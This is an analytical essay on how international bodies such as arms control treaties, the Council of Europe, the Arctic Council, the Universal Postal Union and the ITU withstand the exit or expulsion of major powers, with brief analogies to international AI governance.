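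The treaty's signatories built and paid for most of its monitoring system, a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The German government points out that the system allows an independent check on countries' voluntary promises not to test, even though the treaty is not in force.

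The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can operate even though the treaty is not in force, because it rarely needs the consent of the country being monitored. Seismic waves from an underground explosion cross borders, whereas inspectors who count warheads need access to a base. The signatories also set up a preparatory commission to run the stations while they waited for ratifications, and the data help warn of tsunamis. A technical body is more likely to survive a treaty's legal failure if it can observe from a distance and starts work before the treaty takes effect.

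The network can make a nuclear test hard to hide, but it cannot stop one. It was designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton, roughly a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and a much smaller test could escape notice or look like an earthquake. On-site inspections could settle a doubtful case, but members can demand them only once the treaty is in force. This gap matters now because the United States alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries have met quietly in 2026 to discuss the claim.

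### Leaving because of a state that never joined

The convention against anti-personnel landmines was designed not to depend on rivals. Its members renounce the weapon under all circumstances, whatever their enemies do, because mines go on killing civilians long after a war. The convention grew to more than 160 members even though Russia, China and the United States stayed out.

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The three Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they acted because of Russia's war in Ukraine. No major power had withdrawn from the convention. The five governments had accepted a ban that did not bind Russia while the risk of invasion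 seemed small, and when that risk grew they wanted the same weapons as Russia. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war remains bound by the landmine convention until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension. The ban has held better elsewhere. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and the convention had 163 parties at the end of the year, before Finland and Poland left. But a treaty can keep nearly all its members and still lose the few most likely to use the weapon it bans.

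### Whether withdrawal caused the damage

One objection is that the treaties failed because governments' interests had changed, and the withdrawals only formalized that failure. The INF Treaty fits this explanation well. Russia had stopped complying years before the withdrawals, if the American accusation was correct. China, which was never a party, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. The CFE Treaty's two equal blocs had disappeared long before Russia left.

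Both sides had also grown less satisfied with New START. Liang reports that an American official called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage", and that the United States now wants limits on Chinese weapons too. Russia wants talks to include American missile defences and the British and French arsenals. Trump dismissed the treaty as badly negotiated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). These disagreements did not result from any withdrawal, and a longer notice period would not have resolved them.

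Open Skies fits the objection less well. According to Graef, Russian officials kept saying until early 2021 that they might reconsider if the United States returned. Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal as a candidate, but rejoining would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Air Force was already retiring its two Open Skies aircraft. His government decided in May 2021 to stay out, partly because it thought returning while Russia still broke the rules would send the wrong message. American interests had not changed enough to make the treaty worthless to Biden, but his predecessor's unilateral decision had become difficult to reverse.

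Treaties can also shape the national interests that are supposed to explain them. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of bilateral agreements with the dramatic fall in American and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War. Better relations must account for part of that fall, but a government is more willing to scrap missiles when it can count the ones its rival still has.

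The period since New START expired offers a rough test. If the treaty only recorded what both governments wanted anyway, they should stay near 1,550 deployed warheads without it. After suspending the treaty, and again after it expired, Russia promised to keep to the limits, which suggests it still saw some benefit in them. But less than a year has passed, and without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders cannot be sure that either side has kept to the old limit.

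## Russia's expulsion and exits from European and Arctic bodies after 2022

Major powers usually choose to leave institutions, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the other members of several European and Arctic bodies pushed Russia out or stopped working with it. The Council of Europe's members soon replaced the 7 per cent of its budget that it gave up, but they could not replace its court's authority over Russia. The Arctic Council kept Russia as a member, but scientists lost much of their access to data from half of the Arctic.

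### The Council of Europe expels Russia

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) took away the Russian delegation's votes. The Council is separate from the European Union, and its Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. In 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues of about €33 million a year. A PACE report put the debt at nearly €90 million by the end of 2019 and described a plan to cut 250 of the Council's staff, almost 10 per cent of the total.

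Germany and France then arranged a deal to keep Russia in, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The Russian delegates returned and the payments resumed. The European Stability Initiative, a think tank, had called the withheld dues blackmail and urged the other members to cover the gap, as its *Berlin – Meetings on Russia's membership of the Council of Europe* records.

Council of Europe members were far less patient in 2022, suspending Russia on 25 February, the day after the invasion. On 15 March the Assembly declared unanimously that Russia could no longer be a member, and Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, ended Russia's membership on 16 March. This was the Council's first expulsion, according to RFE/RL's *Council Of Europe Officially Expels Russia After 26 Years Of Membership*. Under the Council's statute, a voluntary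 withdrawal would have taken effect only at the end of the year.

### How the members replaced the money

Agence Europe reported that Russia's 2022 dues to the Council of Europe came to almost €34 million of a €477 million budget, and that all 46 remaining members agreed to pay more. The gap was just over €27 million in 2022 and more than €35 million in 2023. The 2022 figure was roughly Russia's share for the months after its expulsion. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for substantial increase in organisation's budget* quotes the Norwegian parliamentarian Ingjerd Schou, who said the members had covered both sums but that this was "not enough" for the new work their leaders wanted. The members then raised the organisation's funding for 2024–25.

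Russia strained the Council of Europe's budget more by withholding its dues as a member than by leaving. A member in arrears is still assigned a share of the dues, and the other members may hope to collect the debt instead of covering it themselves. Expulsion ends that hope, so they have to divide the cost among themselves. The invasion also made governments more willing to pay than they had been in 2019, and €35 million a year is a small sum for 46 countries.

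### What the Strasbourg court lost

Members of the Council of Europe must accept the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets individuals bring complaints against governments to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia stopped being a party to the convention on 16 September 2022, six months after its expulsion from the Council. The court still handles complaints about violations before that date, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be a Party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022), but it cannot take cases about anything Russia has done since.

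Thousands of complaints against Russia were still awaiting a decision at the European Court of Human Rights. The court has kept deciding them without Russia's participation, and in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The court has little chance of enforcing these rulings, because in June 2022 Russia passed laws against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March.

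Before its expulsion from the Council of Europe in 2022, Russia usually paid the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights ordered, but it often left the law or practice behind the violation unchanged. When the court's jurisdiction ended, individual victims therefore lost a real chance of compensation, but the wider loss was smaller because the court's rulings had often not led to reform.

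### Whether expulsion was worth it

Supporters of expulsion argued that Russia had made its own membership meaningless. "Russia's actions alone have led to this outcome," said Ann Linde, Sweden's foreign minister, in VOA's *Russia No Longer a Council of Europe Member* (2022). The legal scholars Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou and Donal Coffey had described a "persistent and clear disregard" for the organisation's values, citing Russia's occupation of other members' territory and its refusal to follow some of the court's judgments, according to Wikipedia's *Russia in the Council of Europe*. The patience shown in the 2019 deal had also failed, since Russia invaded Ukraine less than three years after its delegates returned.

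Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accused NATO and EU countries of abusing their majority. Thorbjørn Jagland, who led the Council of Europe until 2019, had made a stronger case against expulsion, arguing that ordinary Russians would lose the court while their government lost very little. This happened, but by March 2022 keeping Russia in would probably not have prevented it. Russia had announced that it would also renounce the convention, which takes six months, so the court's jurisdiction would have ended at about the same time. Russia may have announced this only because expulsion was coming, but the remaining members had few ways to make it stay.

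The Council of Europe has since taken on work that would have been very awkward with Russia as a member. It and the EU have agreed to set up an international court to try Russia for the crime of aggression, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Amid EU push, Council of Europe launches rival bid to use Russian assets to help Ukraine*. This is some evidence that an organisation based on shared values can become more coherent by losing a member that rejects them. But Turkey also defied the European Court of Human Rights, keeping the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison for years after a 2019 judgment called for his release, and the other members did not expel it.

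### The Arctic Council works around Russia

The Arctic Council brings together the eight states with Arctic territory and six organisations of Indigenous peoples. It was founded in 1996 to promote sustainable development and protect the environment. Russia has more than half of the Arctic coastline and about half of the region's population, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report on the council's thirtieth anniversary, *Арктический совет встречает свое 30-летие в состоянии кризиса*.

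The Arctic Council decides by consensus, so its members cannot formally exclude Russia without its consent, as Balton and Haig (2026) point out in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*. Russia held the rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. In March 2022 the other seven members stopped taking part, and in June they resumed projects that did not involve Russia.

Accounts differ on how much work continued. Balton and Haig, citing an American official's article of March 2023, say roughly 60 per cent of projects could continue. Kommersant reported that two thirds of 130 projects were frozen as of May 2023. One count may include every project allowed to continue and the other only active ones, but neither source explains its method.

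Cooperation with Russia in the Arctic Council resumed gradually. Norway took over the chair in May 2023 after discreet talks with Moscow, and later that year the working groups, in which experts do most of the Council's work, could again communicate with Russian colleagues in writing. Online meetings followed in February 2024. When Denmark took the chair in May 2025, the members approved plans for 41 projects, including the first new ones since the invasion.

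Online meetings are a poor substitute for meeting in person. The working groups' members live in such widely spread time zones that a meeting of more than a few hours keeps somebody up at night, and internet connections in remote communities often fail. Balton and Haig want the groups to meet in person again. They argue that Western governments already meet Russian officials in many other bodies, including at yearly meetings under an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The governments reply that closer contact would treat Russia as a normal partner while it is still fighting in Ukraine. Balton and Haig accept that full cooperation is impossible during the war, but think limited technical contact would serve Western interests.

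Arctic Council ministers have not met since 2022, and senior officials have held no formal meetings in person, according to the Norwegian government's *The Arctic Council*. In 2026 the Danish chair brought senior officials, Indigenous representatives and the heads of the working groups into joint discussions for the first time since the invasion, according to Arctic Portal's *Arctic Council Tests New Consultation Model to Strengthen Cooperation Amid Ongoing Challenges*. These consultations were about planning future work, so they fell far short of normal business.

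Russia remains in the Arctic Council but participates only partly. It has not paid its modest share of the secretariat's costs since 2022, and in 2025 it blocked a search and rescue workshop that the Netherlands had offered to host. Vladislav Maslennikov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said in September 2026 that Russia was not trying to replace the council, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026)). By November he was warning that it could become a "suitcase without a handle", hard to carry but impossible to throw away (Sputnik's *NATO's Arctic Push Could Turn Arctic Council Into 'Suitcase Without Handle'* (2026)).

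Removing Russia would not have left the Arctic Council united, because its seven Western members no longer agree among themselves either. President Trump has said that the United States should acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and in May 2025 his administration objected to any direct mention of climate change in the statement marking the change of chair.

### The gap in the data

*Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues, 2024) examines how the loss of Russian cooperation affects scientists' picture of the Arctic. It uses 60 station locations above 59° north, 17 of them in Russia, from INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north. It compares how well the stations represent conditions across the whole region with and without the Russian ones.

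They could not measure conditions everywhere, so they used eight climate models to estimate eight variables, including temperature, snow depth and soil carbon. For each variable, they compared the distribution of values at the stations with the distribution across the Arctic. Their measure of bias, *D*, is the largest difference between the share of the Arctic and the share of stations below any given value. If half of the Arctic but only 30 per cent of the stations are colder than a certain temperature, the difference at that temperature is 0.2. The medians below show the direction of the bias.

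| Median, averaged across the models | All stations | Without Russia | Whole Arctic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −5.3°C | −4.6°C | −7.7°C |
| Yearly rain and snow | 588 mm | 625 mm | 490 mm |
| Carbon in plants, per square metre | 0.35 kg | 0.16 kg | 0.56 kg |
| Carbon in soil, per square metre | 5.8 kg | 4.9 kg | 9.5 kg |
| Net plant growth, in carbon per square metre | 49 g | 20 g | 46 g |

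Even the full network was biased, because its stations tend to be in the warmer and wetter parts of the Arctic. Losing Russia made this worse for almost every variable. The typical station was too warm by 2.4°C with Russia included and by 3.1°C without it. The full network's figure for plant growth was close to the regional figure, but without Russia it fell to less than half the regional figure. The network also no longer covered any of Siberia's vast conifer forest. For precipitation and plant carbon, the added bias was about as large as the change the models project by the end of the century if emissions stay very high.

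The study used modelled conditions to measure how representative the station locations are, so it does not show that estimates of Arctic warming are now wrong by 80 years' worth of change. Researchers who know about a bias can partly correct for it, and satellites still observe Siberia. But satellites cannot measure everything, and some of their readings need checking against instruments on the ground.

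New stations outside Russia can fill only part of the gap. Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024) studied the sites that measure carbon dioxide and methane rising from the land in *Russian collaboration loss risks permafrost carbon emissions network*. Russia has about two thirds of the northern permafrost, the frozen ground that releases these gases as it thaws. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full network scored 0.55 for how well it represented the Arctic's variety of ecosystems. Without 27 Russian sites the score fell to 0.36, and building 27 new sites in North America would raise it only to 0.43. That would recover just over a third of the loss, and building more sites there would still not recover all of it, because some Russian landscapes have no North American equivalent.

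A database of AI accidents or large training runs would have a similar weakness if a leading AI state stopped reporting. The other members could report more, but their reports would cover different companies and perhaps less capable systems.

The pause at the Arctic Council is only one cause of the missing data, since the INTERACT stations and the carbon sites belong to separate scientific networks. Rees and Büntgen (2024), in *Russian dilemma for global arctic science*, also blame sanctions on equipment, Western bans on work with Russian institutions, and Russian scientists' fear of being seen working with colleagues in "unfriendly" countries. Russia's share of international work in Arctic research was already falling before the war. The permafrost researcher Dmitry Streletskiy told AFP in *Scientists warn missing Russian data causing Arctic climate blind spots* (2024) that Russians were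 collecting data but not sharing them, so part of the record could be restored if relations improve.

### Neighbours of the Baltic and the Barents Sea

The Council of the Baltic Sea States suspended Russia in March 2022, and Russia announced in May that it would leave. Russia has only two short stretches of Baltic coast, around St Petersburg and Kaliningrad. The ten remaining states can continue most of their joint work, such as fighting human trafficking, and can discuss threats from Russia more openly. But they cannot deal with pollution from the Russian coast without Russia's help.

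The Barents Euro-Arctic Council was created to promote cooperation across the northern borders of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Its Western members suspended work with Russia in 2022. Russia quit in September 2023, shortly before it was due to take the chair, complaining that Finland had not confirmed the handover. Most of the Barents region's land and people are in Russia, and the Nordic countries had other ways to work with one another, so Russia's departure removed the main reason for a separate organisation.

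The two cases suggest that how well a body withstands a departure depends more on its purpose than on the size of the member it loses. Members that mainly uphold common standards can apply them as well as before, or better, but those that manage a shared sea, region or technology lose part of what they are trying to manage. Many institutions do both. The Council of Europe upholds standards, but its court was also meant to protect people in Russia, who did not benefit from the greater coherence among the remaining members.

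### Losing elections but staying in

At the UN, members mostly penalised Russia without removing it. The General Assembly suspended it from the Human Rights Council in April 2022, and Russia failed to win back a seat in 2023. It also lost its places on the governing councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 2022 and the International Maritime Organization in 2023. It stayed a member of both organisations and kept the same duties on air and sea safety.

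After such a defeat, a state loses prestige and some influence, but the organisation's rules still apply to its airspace and ships. Legal disputes can also continue through the organisation. In May 2025, ICAO's council found Russia responsible for the attack on flight MH17, two months before the Strasbourg court did the same. Russia rejected both findings, but it challenged the ICAO decision at the International Court of Justice, as the aviation treaty allows.

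## Why postal and telecommunications bodies rarely lose great powers

Russia stayed in the aviation and shipping organisations after losing elections there because its aircraft and ships still have to deal with other countries. Great powers stay for similar reasons in two of the oldest international organisations, the Universal Postal Union (UPU) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which manages radio frequencies and sets technical standards. A state that left either would lose services it wants. The United States nonetheless gave notice in 2018 that it would leave the UPU, and the other members changed the rules to keep it.

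### Two kinds of agreement

In a coordination problem, each state wants to do what the others do. Suppose two states need a common format for the customs data on parcels, but state A's computers already use format X and state B's use format Y.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

If both states use X, B gets a payoff of 4, though it would prefer that both use Y. If B switches alone, it gets nothing because neither state can read the other's data, so nobody has to inspect B or punish it for leaving.

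Under other agreements, states are tempted to cheat because each gains most by breaking the rules while the others follow them, as with the two rivals in the earlier arms control example.

| | B keeps the limit | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 5, 5 | −10, 15 |
| **A leaves** | 15, −10 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 10 if it leaves, whereas a state that abandons a shared data format hurts itself.

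States that want to coordinate still disagree about the terms. If states A and B both use standard X, B can threaten to leave unless A accepts standard Y. Carrying out the threat would lower B's payoff by 4 and A's by 6, so A may well give in.

### What holds members in a network

Postal and telephone services have network effects, so they become more useful to each user as more people join. The Universal Postal Union (UPU) has 192 member countries. A state that leaves loses its guaranteed connection to 191 others, while each of them loses only one. To replace all of those connections, the state would have to negotiate 191 separate agreements.

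Mail to the United States, however, made up 15 per cent of the world's postal traffic in the year to August 2025, according to the UPU. The other members therefore had much more to lose from an American exit than from a small country's.

Governments also give up little sovereignty by joining. The UPU's rules leave customs policy to each member, and the ITU's constitution leaves states free to run their military radio installations. This may be one reason technical organisations cease to exist less often than economic ones.

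### The postal dispute of 2018 and 2019

When someone in China mails a packet to Ohio, the Chinese post keeps the postage, but the American post has to deliver the packet. The destination country's post collects a payment for this delivery, called terminal dues, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under a system dating from 1969, developing countries, including China, paid lower rates than rich ones.

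Low rates became expensive for the United States once online shops began sending huge numbers of small packets. A Chinese seller could sometimes ship to an American customer for less than an American seller could. Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, estimated that this cost the US Postal Service about $500 million a year.

American governments had long wanted higher rates. Southwick (1999), in *Statement of the Representative of the United States*, urged members in Beijing to go beyond the transitional deal they had just reached. But the US Postal Service had described later terms as a "reasonable compromise" that would significantly improve its cost coverage. So the pressure to break with the UPU seems to have come mainly from the White House.

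In October 2018, after talks had failed, the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU). According to Baadke's *United States will pull out of UPU, White House announces*, it wanted "self-declared rates", which would let each country set its own charge for delivering foreign mail, to be in place by 1 January 2020 at the latest. It promised to stay if the members solved the problem.

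The UPU normally revises its rates at a congress held every four years, but its members called an extraordinary congress in Geneva for September 2019, less than a year after the American notice of withdrawal. They considered three proposals and added a fourth during the meeting.

| Option | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keep the existing rate structure but speed up planned increases | Members did not adopt it |
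| B | Let all countries set their own rates immediately | Members rejected it by 78 votes to 57 |
| C | Speed up increases and phase in self-declared rates from 2021 to 2025 | Members reworked it into Option V |
| V | Let large importers set their own rates from July 2020 and other countries from January 2021 | Members adopted it by acclamation |

To qualify for the early date, a country had to receive more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post, including small packets, a year. UPU's *Factsheet* (2019) lists three safeguards for other countries. A country that set its own rates had to let the sending countries do the same, annual caps limited the increases, and countries that sent very little mail could keep paying less.

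Navarro, who led the American delegation, announced that it had "more than achieved the President's goal" (UPU, 2019). On 15 October, two days before its exit was due to take effect, the United States gave formal notice that it would stay, according to NACo's *Compromise ensures U.S. remains in the Universal Postal Union*.

### Whether the union held its member or gave way

The United States had good reasons to stay in the UPU. If it had left, it would have had to negotiate bilateral agreements. NALC, the American letter carriers' union, opposed leaving because withdrawal threatened $2.6 billion of international mail revenue, on which the Postal Service made a profit of about $600 million despite losing money on small packets. The Postal Service might have gained up to the $500 million a year that Navarro complained about if the agreements had gone well, but it would have lost the $600 million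 if they had failed and the mail had stopped.

The other members still gave the United States most of what it wanted, only six months after its deadline. A Chinese postal official expected his country to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues, but thought the overall effect would be small because China would also collect more on the mail it received.

The threat worked partly because the members could meet the demand by changing a price. Fifty-seven countries had also voted for the immediate change that the United States preferred. The network gave both sides a strong reason to settle, but a large member willing to risk leaving could still get better terms.

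### A collapse in parcels without an exit

Six years later the United States disrupted the mail far more without giving notice of withdrawal. On 30 July 2025 President Trump ordered an end to duty-free entry for parcels worth up to $800. The number of such shipments had risen over a decade from 134 million to about 1.4 billion a year, according to CBS News' *Postal traffic to U.S. fell 80% after Trump administration stopped exemption* (2025). From 29 August, carriers such as airlines, or firms approved by American customs, had to collect the duty. The airlines were unwilling or unable to collect it, and foreign postal services had not yet arranged to work with the approved firms.

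On the day the rule took effect, postal traffic to the United States was 81 per cent lower than a week earlier, the UPU (2025) reported, and 88 postal operators suspended some or all of their services. The United States received 15 per cent of the world's postal traffic, so a fall of that size would remove about 12 per cent of the total while it lasted (0.81 × 0.15). On 3 October, traffic to the United States was still 70.7 per cent below its earlier level, according to the UPU.

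The United States broke no UPU rule. It had a right to change its customs policy and no duty to consult anyone first. Governments give up little by joining the UPU because they keep this freedom, but it also left the other members with no legal means of stopping the order.

To help posts adapt, the UPU quickly developed software that calculates the duty and lets them collect it from the sender. Belize used this system to resume shipments in January 2026, according to The San Pedro Sun's *Resumption of shipments of Goods to the United States* (2026). The Philippines lifted its last restrictions in April, according to SunStar's *PHLPost announces full resumption of US-bound parcel services* (2026).

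The damage outlasted the suspensions. Infobae's *La red postal mundial pierde ingresos, afectada por las tensiones comerciales* (2026) reports that postal exchanges between countries fell by an average of 10 per cent in the year to July 2026. The UPU attributes the fall partly to the American change and a new European Union duty of €3 per item, but the European duty began only on 1 July, so it can explain little of the fall.

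The incentive to stay in the postal union may also be weakening. Adjusted for inflation, the revenue of the world's postal operators fell from $606 billion in 2021 to $563.4 billion in 2024, and their share of the growing parcel market is shrinking. A state has less to lose by leaving the union if its people can send parcels through private carriers.

### The telecommunication union

Radio waves cross borders, and two satellites that use the same frequency can interfere with each other's signals. The ITU manages frequencies and satellite orbits under a treaty called the Radio Regulations. States register the frequencies their satellites use, and other members must avoid interfering with those signals. A state outside the ITU would have no agreed way to claim this protection, which matters especially to the United States because its companies operate most of the world's active satellites.

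The ITU began in 1865 as a telegraph union of European states and survived both world wars. Warring states cut their direct links, but the union's small office in neutral Switzerland stayed open. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles put the pre-war postal and telegraph conventions back into effect between Germany and the Allies.

The Soviet Union also stayed in both the ITU and the UPU during the Cold War. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name the WHO, UNESCO and the GATT among the organisations that lost Soviet-bloc members between 1949 and 1952, but not the ITU or the UPU. The governments that left the WHO because it gave them too little apparently still wanted international mail delivery and broadcasts free of interference.

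A state can remain in the ITU and still jam its neighbours' signals. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites. The board can investigate and appeal to governments, but it cannot punish them.

States that dislike the ITU's direction can also take work elsewhere without leaving. The ITU's then deputy head said in iTnews' *International Telecommunications Union gets new head* that companies do most of the work on standards, and they can do it in other bodies too. The industry partnership 3GPP writes the main mobile phone standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force writes the internet's basic protocols. In 2012 the United States and more than 50 other states refused to sign a revised ITU treaty, partly because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet. When Huawei and other Chinese organisations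 later proposed a new internet protocol at the ITU, Western critics argued that the work belonged at the Internet Engineering Task Force. An organisation can lose some of its importance this way even if every member stays.

### The conference of November 2026

At a three-week meeting in Doha in November 2026, the ITU's members re-elected its American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). In 2022 she beat a Russian rival by 139 votes to 25. The United States and China won seats on the 48-member council that governs the ITU between conferences, but Russia did not, as Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) shows.

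The 179 states that took part agreed on their priorities by consensus. These include supporting international standards for AI and helping developing countries use it, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that the states also approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031.

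The American review of memberships seems to have spared both organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the United States chose to leave smaller bodies in which it had less influence, and the formal organisations they name from the January 2026 exit list deal with timber, lead and zinc, cultural heritage and development in Asia. The ITU doesn't fit their description, because its head is American.

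### How far AI resembles the post

Some of AI governance is a coordination problem. If regulators described AI accidents in the same format, they could combine their records, and a company could prepare one report for several countries. Developers would also benefit from common ways to present test results or label AI-generated images. A state that left such an arrangement would mostly inconvenience its own companies. The consensus in Doha suggests that even rival powers can agree to support AI standards, although this support does not commit them to any restrictions.

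An international AI body could still have a weaker hold on a leading AI state than the postal system has on great powers. In the parcel example, suppose both states use format Y and A's gain is only 4. If A switches to X and B follows to keep trading, A's gain rises to 6. A state whose companies supply many of the world's best models might expect other countries to follow it in the same way.

Agreeing on a format for accident reports is also easier than filing them. An honest report can embarrass a company or reveal technical secrets, so each government may want to read the others' reports while holding back its own.

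Limits on training are closer to arms control. This would change if a government believed that an uncontrolled system was likely to harm the country that built it. In the arms example, leaving always makes a state better off by 10, so an expected loss of more than 10 from accidents at home would keep it in. A government that thought the danger was small would still leave unless inspections and penalties deterred it.

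The postal dispute suggests that a powerful member of a central AI agency might still threaten to leave unless it got looser limits, even if leaving also meant losing its vote on shared standards.

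## Overlapping institutions as protection against an exit

The members of the Universal Postal Union had good reason to bargain with the United States, because no other body could have taken over the union's work. In many other fields, several institutions do related work, and if a major power leaves one, the others may be able to fill the gap. This overlap protects against an exit only if the other institutions can do the same job and no single government can disable them all.

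### Redundancy and graceful degradation

Redundancy means that more than one body can perform the same function. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, although reformers of public administration have usually treated it as waste. Landau described an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft.

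The landing also illustrates graceful degradation, in which a system loses function in proportion to the damage instead of all at once. An institution degrades gracefully if losing one member or office stops some of its work and leaves the rest intact.

Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. If *n* bodies each fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 0.2, the chance of total failure is 0.2 with one body, 0.04 with two and 0.008 with three. Each extra body divides that risk by five, though it may cost as much as the one before.

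When every part is essential, however, the whole is less reliable than its parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post on military procurement that quotes Landau at length, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable. If every step has to work, the process succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time.

Overlap can also expose mistakes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. The US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch, and it took a second supplier, SpaceX, to show that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Similarly, a second disease laboratory or inspectorate lets governments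 check the first.

### Bodies that share a field without sharing a job

Political scientists use the term regime complex for several overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. Orsini's *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* traces the idea to Raustiala and Victor's 2004 study of the rules on genetic resources. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Keohane and Victor applied it to climate policy, which they described as "a loosely coupled set of specific regimes". They thought attempts to build one comprehensive climate regime were unlikely to succeed, and that a regime complex could adapt more easily in such an uncertain field.

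They attached conditions to this claim. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center lists six standards a regime complex should meet: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (roughly, whether its rules rest on sound knowledge). The climate arrangements of the time fell short of these standards. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, Keohane (2010) conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better and recommended making "the best of a bad situation".

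An argument that regime complexes are flexible does not settle whether they can withstand the exit of a major power. A regime complex may contain very little redundancy because its institutions do different jobs. In climate policy, for example, the UN climate convention hosts negotiations, the IPCC assesses the science, and carbon markets put a price on emissions. A carbon market could not take over the IPCC's scientific assessments if the IPCC closed.

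Suppose three bodies each fail independently with probability 0.2. If any one of them can do the whole job, the job stops only when all three fail, which has probability 0.008. If each does a different and essential part, the job is incomplete whenever any of them fails, which has probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. Dividing a single agency's work among three specialised bodies would therefore raise the risk of losing something essential from 0.2 to nearly 0.5. The damage would usually be smaller, since two of the three parts would probably continue, but neither remaining body could take over the lost part.

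### Whether overlap helps organisations survive

Overlapping organisations could also harm each other by issuing conflicting rules and competing for the same governments' money. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (Reinsberg, 2024) tested this on 534 organisations.

Reinsberg recorded which of nine subjects each organisation dealt with, such as health or trade, and which of eight tasks it performed, such as monitoring or funding. For each pair of organisations, Reinsberg calculated subject similarity and task similarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied them to get the pair's overlap. Each similarity is the number of items the two organisations share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. If one body covers health and the environment and another covers only health, their subject similarity is 1 ÷ √(2 × 1), or 0.71. If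 the first has three tasks and the second has two of the same three, their task similarity is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82. Their overlap is then about 0.58. An organisation's score is its average overlap with all the others.

Organisations with more overlap were more likely to survive. With other characteristics held constant, the estimated chance of survival rose from 57.5 per cent for an organisation with the least overlap at its founding to 89.7 per cent for one with the most. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 41 to 74 per cent and 81 to 99 per cent respectively.

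The effect appeared only where the overlapping organisations had members in common, and only in the half of the sample where the most powerful states shared more memberships. Reinsberg attributes this to forum-shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give it the answer it wants. States with this choice have a reason to preserve several similar organisations. The study found no sign that organisations without common members survived longer by helping one another.

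If overlapping organisations last because powerful states find them useful, overlap may protect them less once one of those states no longer does. The study measured the survival of each organisation and did not examine whether one took over another's work after an exit. Reinsberg also cautions that the tests do not establish causation. Governments may create more bodies in fields where they already want to cooperate, and those bodies would tend to last even without the overlap.

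An organisation may also survive but barely function. In a smaller sample of 43 regional economic organisations, 35 had been such "zombies" at some point. Overlap made this more likely for organisations with few powerful member states and less likely for those with many.

The European Union offers a better example of a backup that governments used after an exit. Reinsberg cites research on Permanent Structured Cooperation, a framework for joint defence projects. Governments left it unused while they preferred other arrangements, then revived it when Brexit created a need for closer defence cooperation. Doubts about President Trump's commitment to NATO probably contributed too. An unused legal framework costs almost nothing to keep, although governments still have to supply money and troops when they use it.

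### Investment treaties

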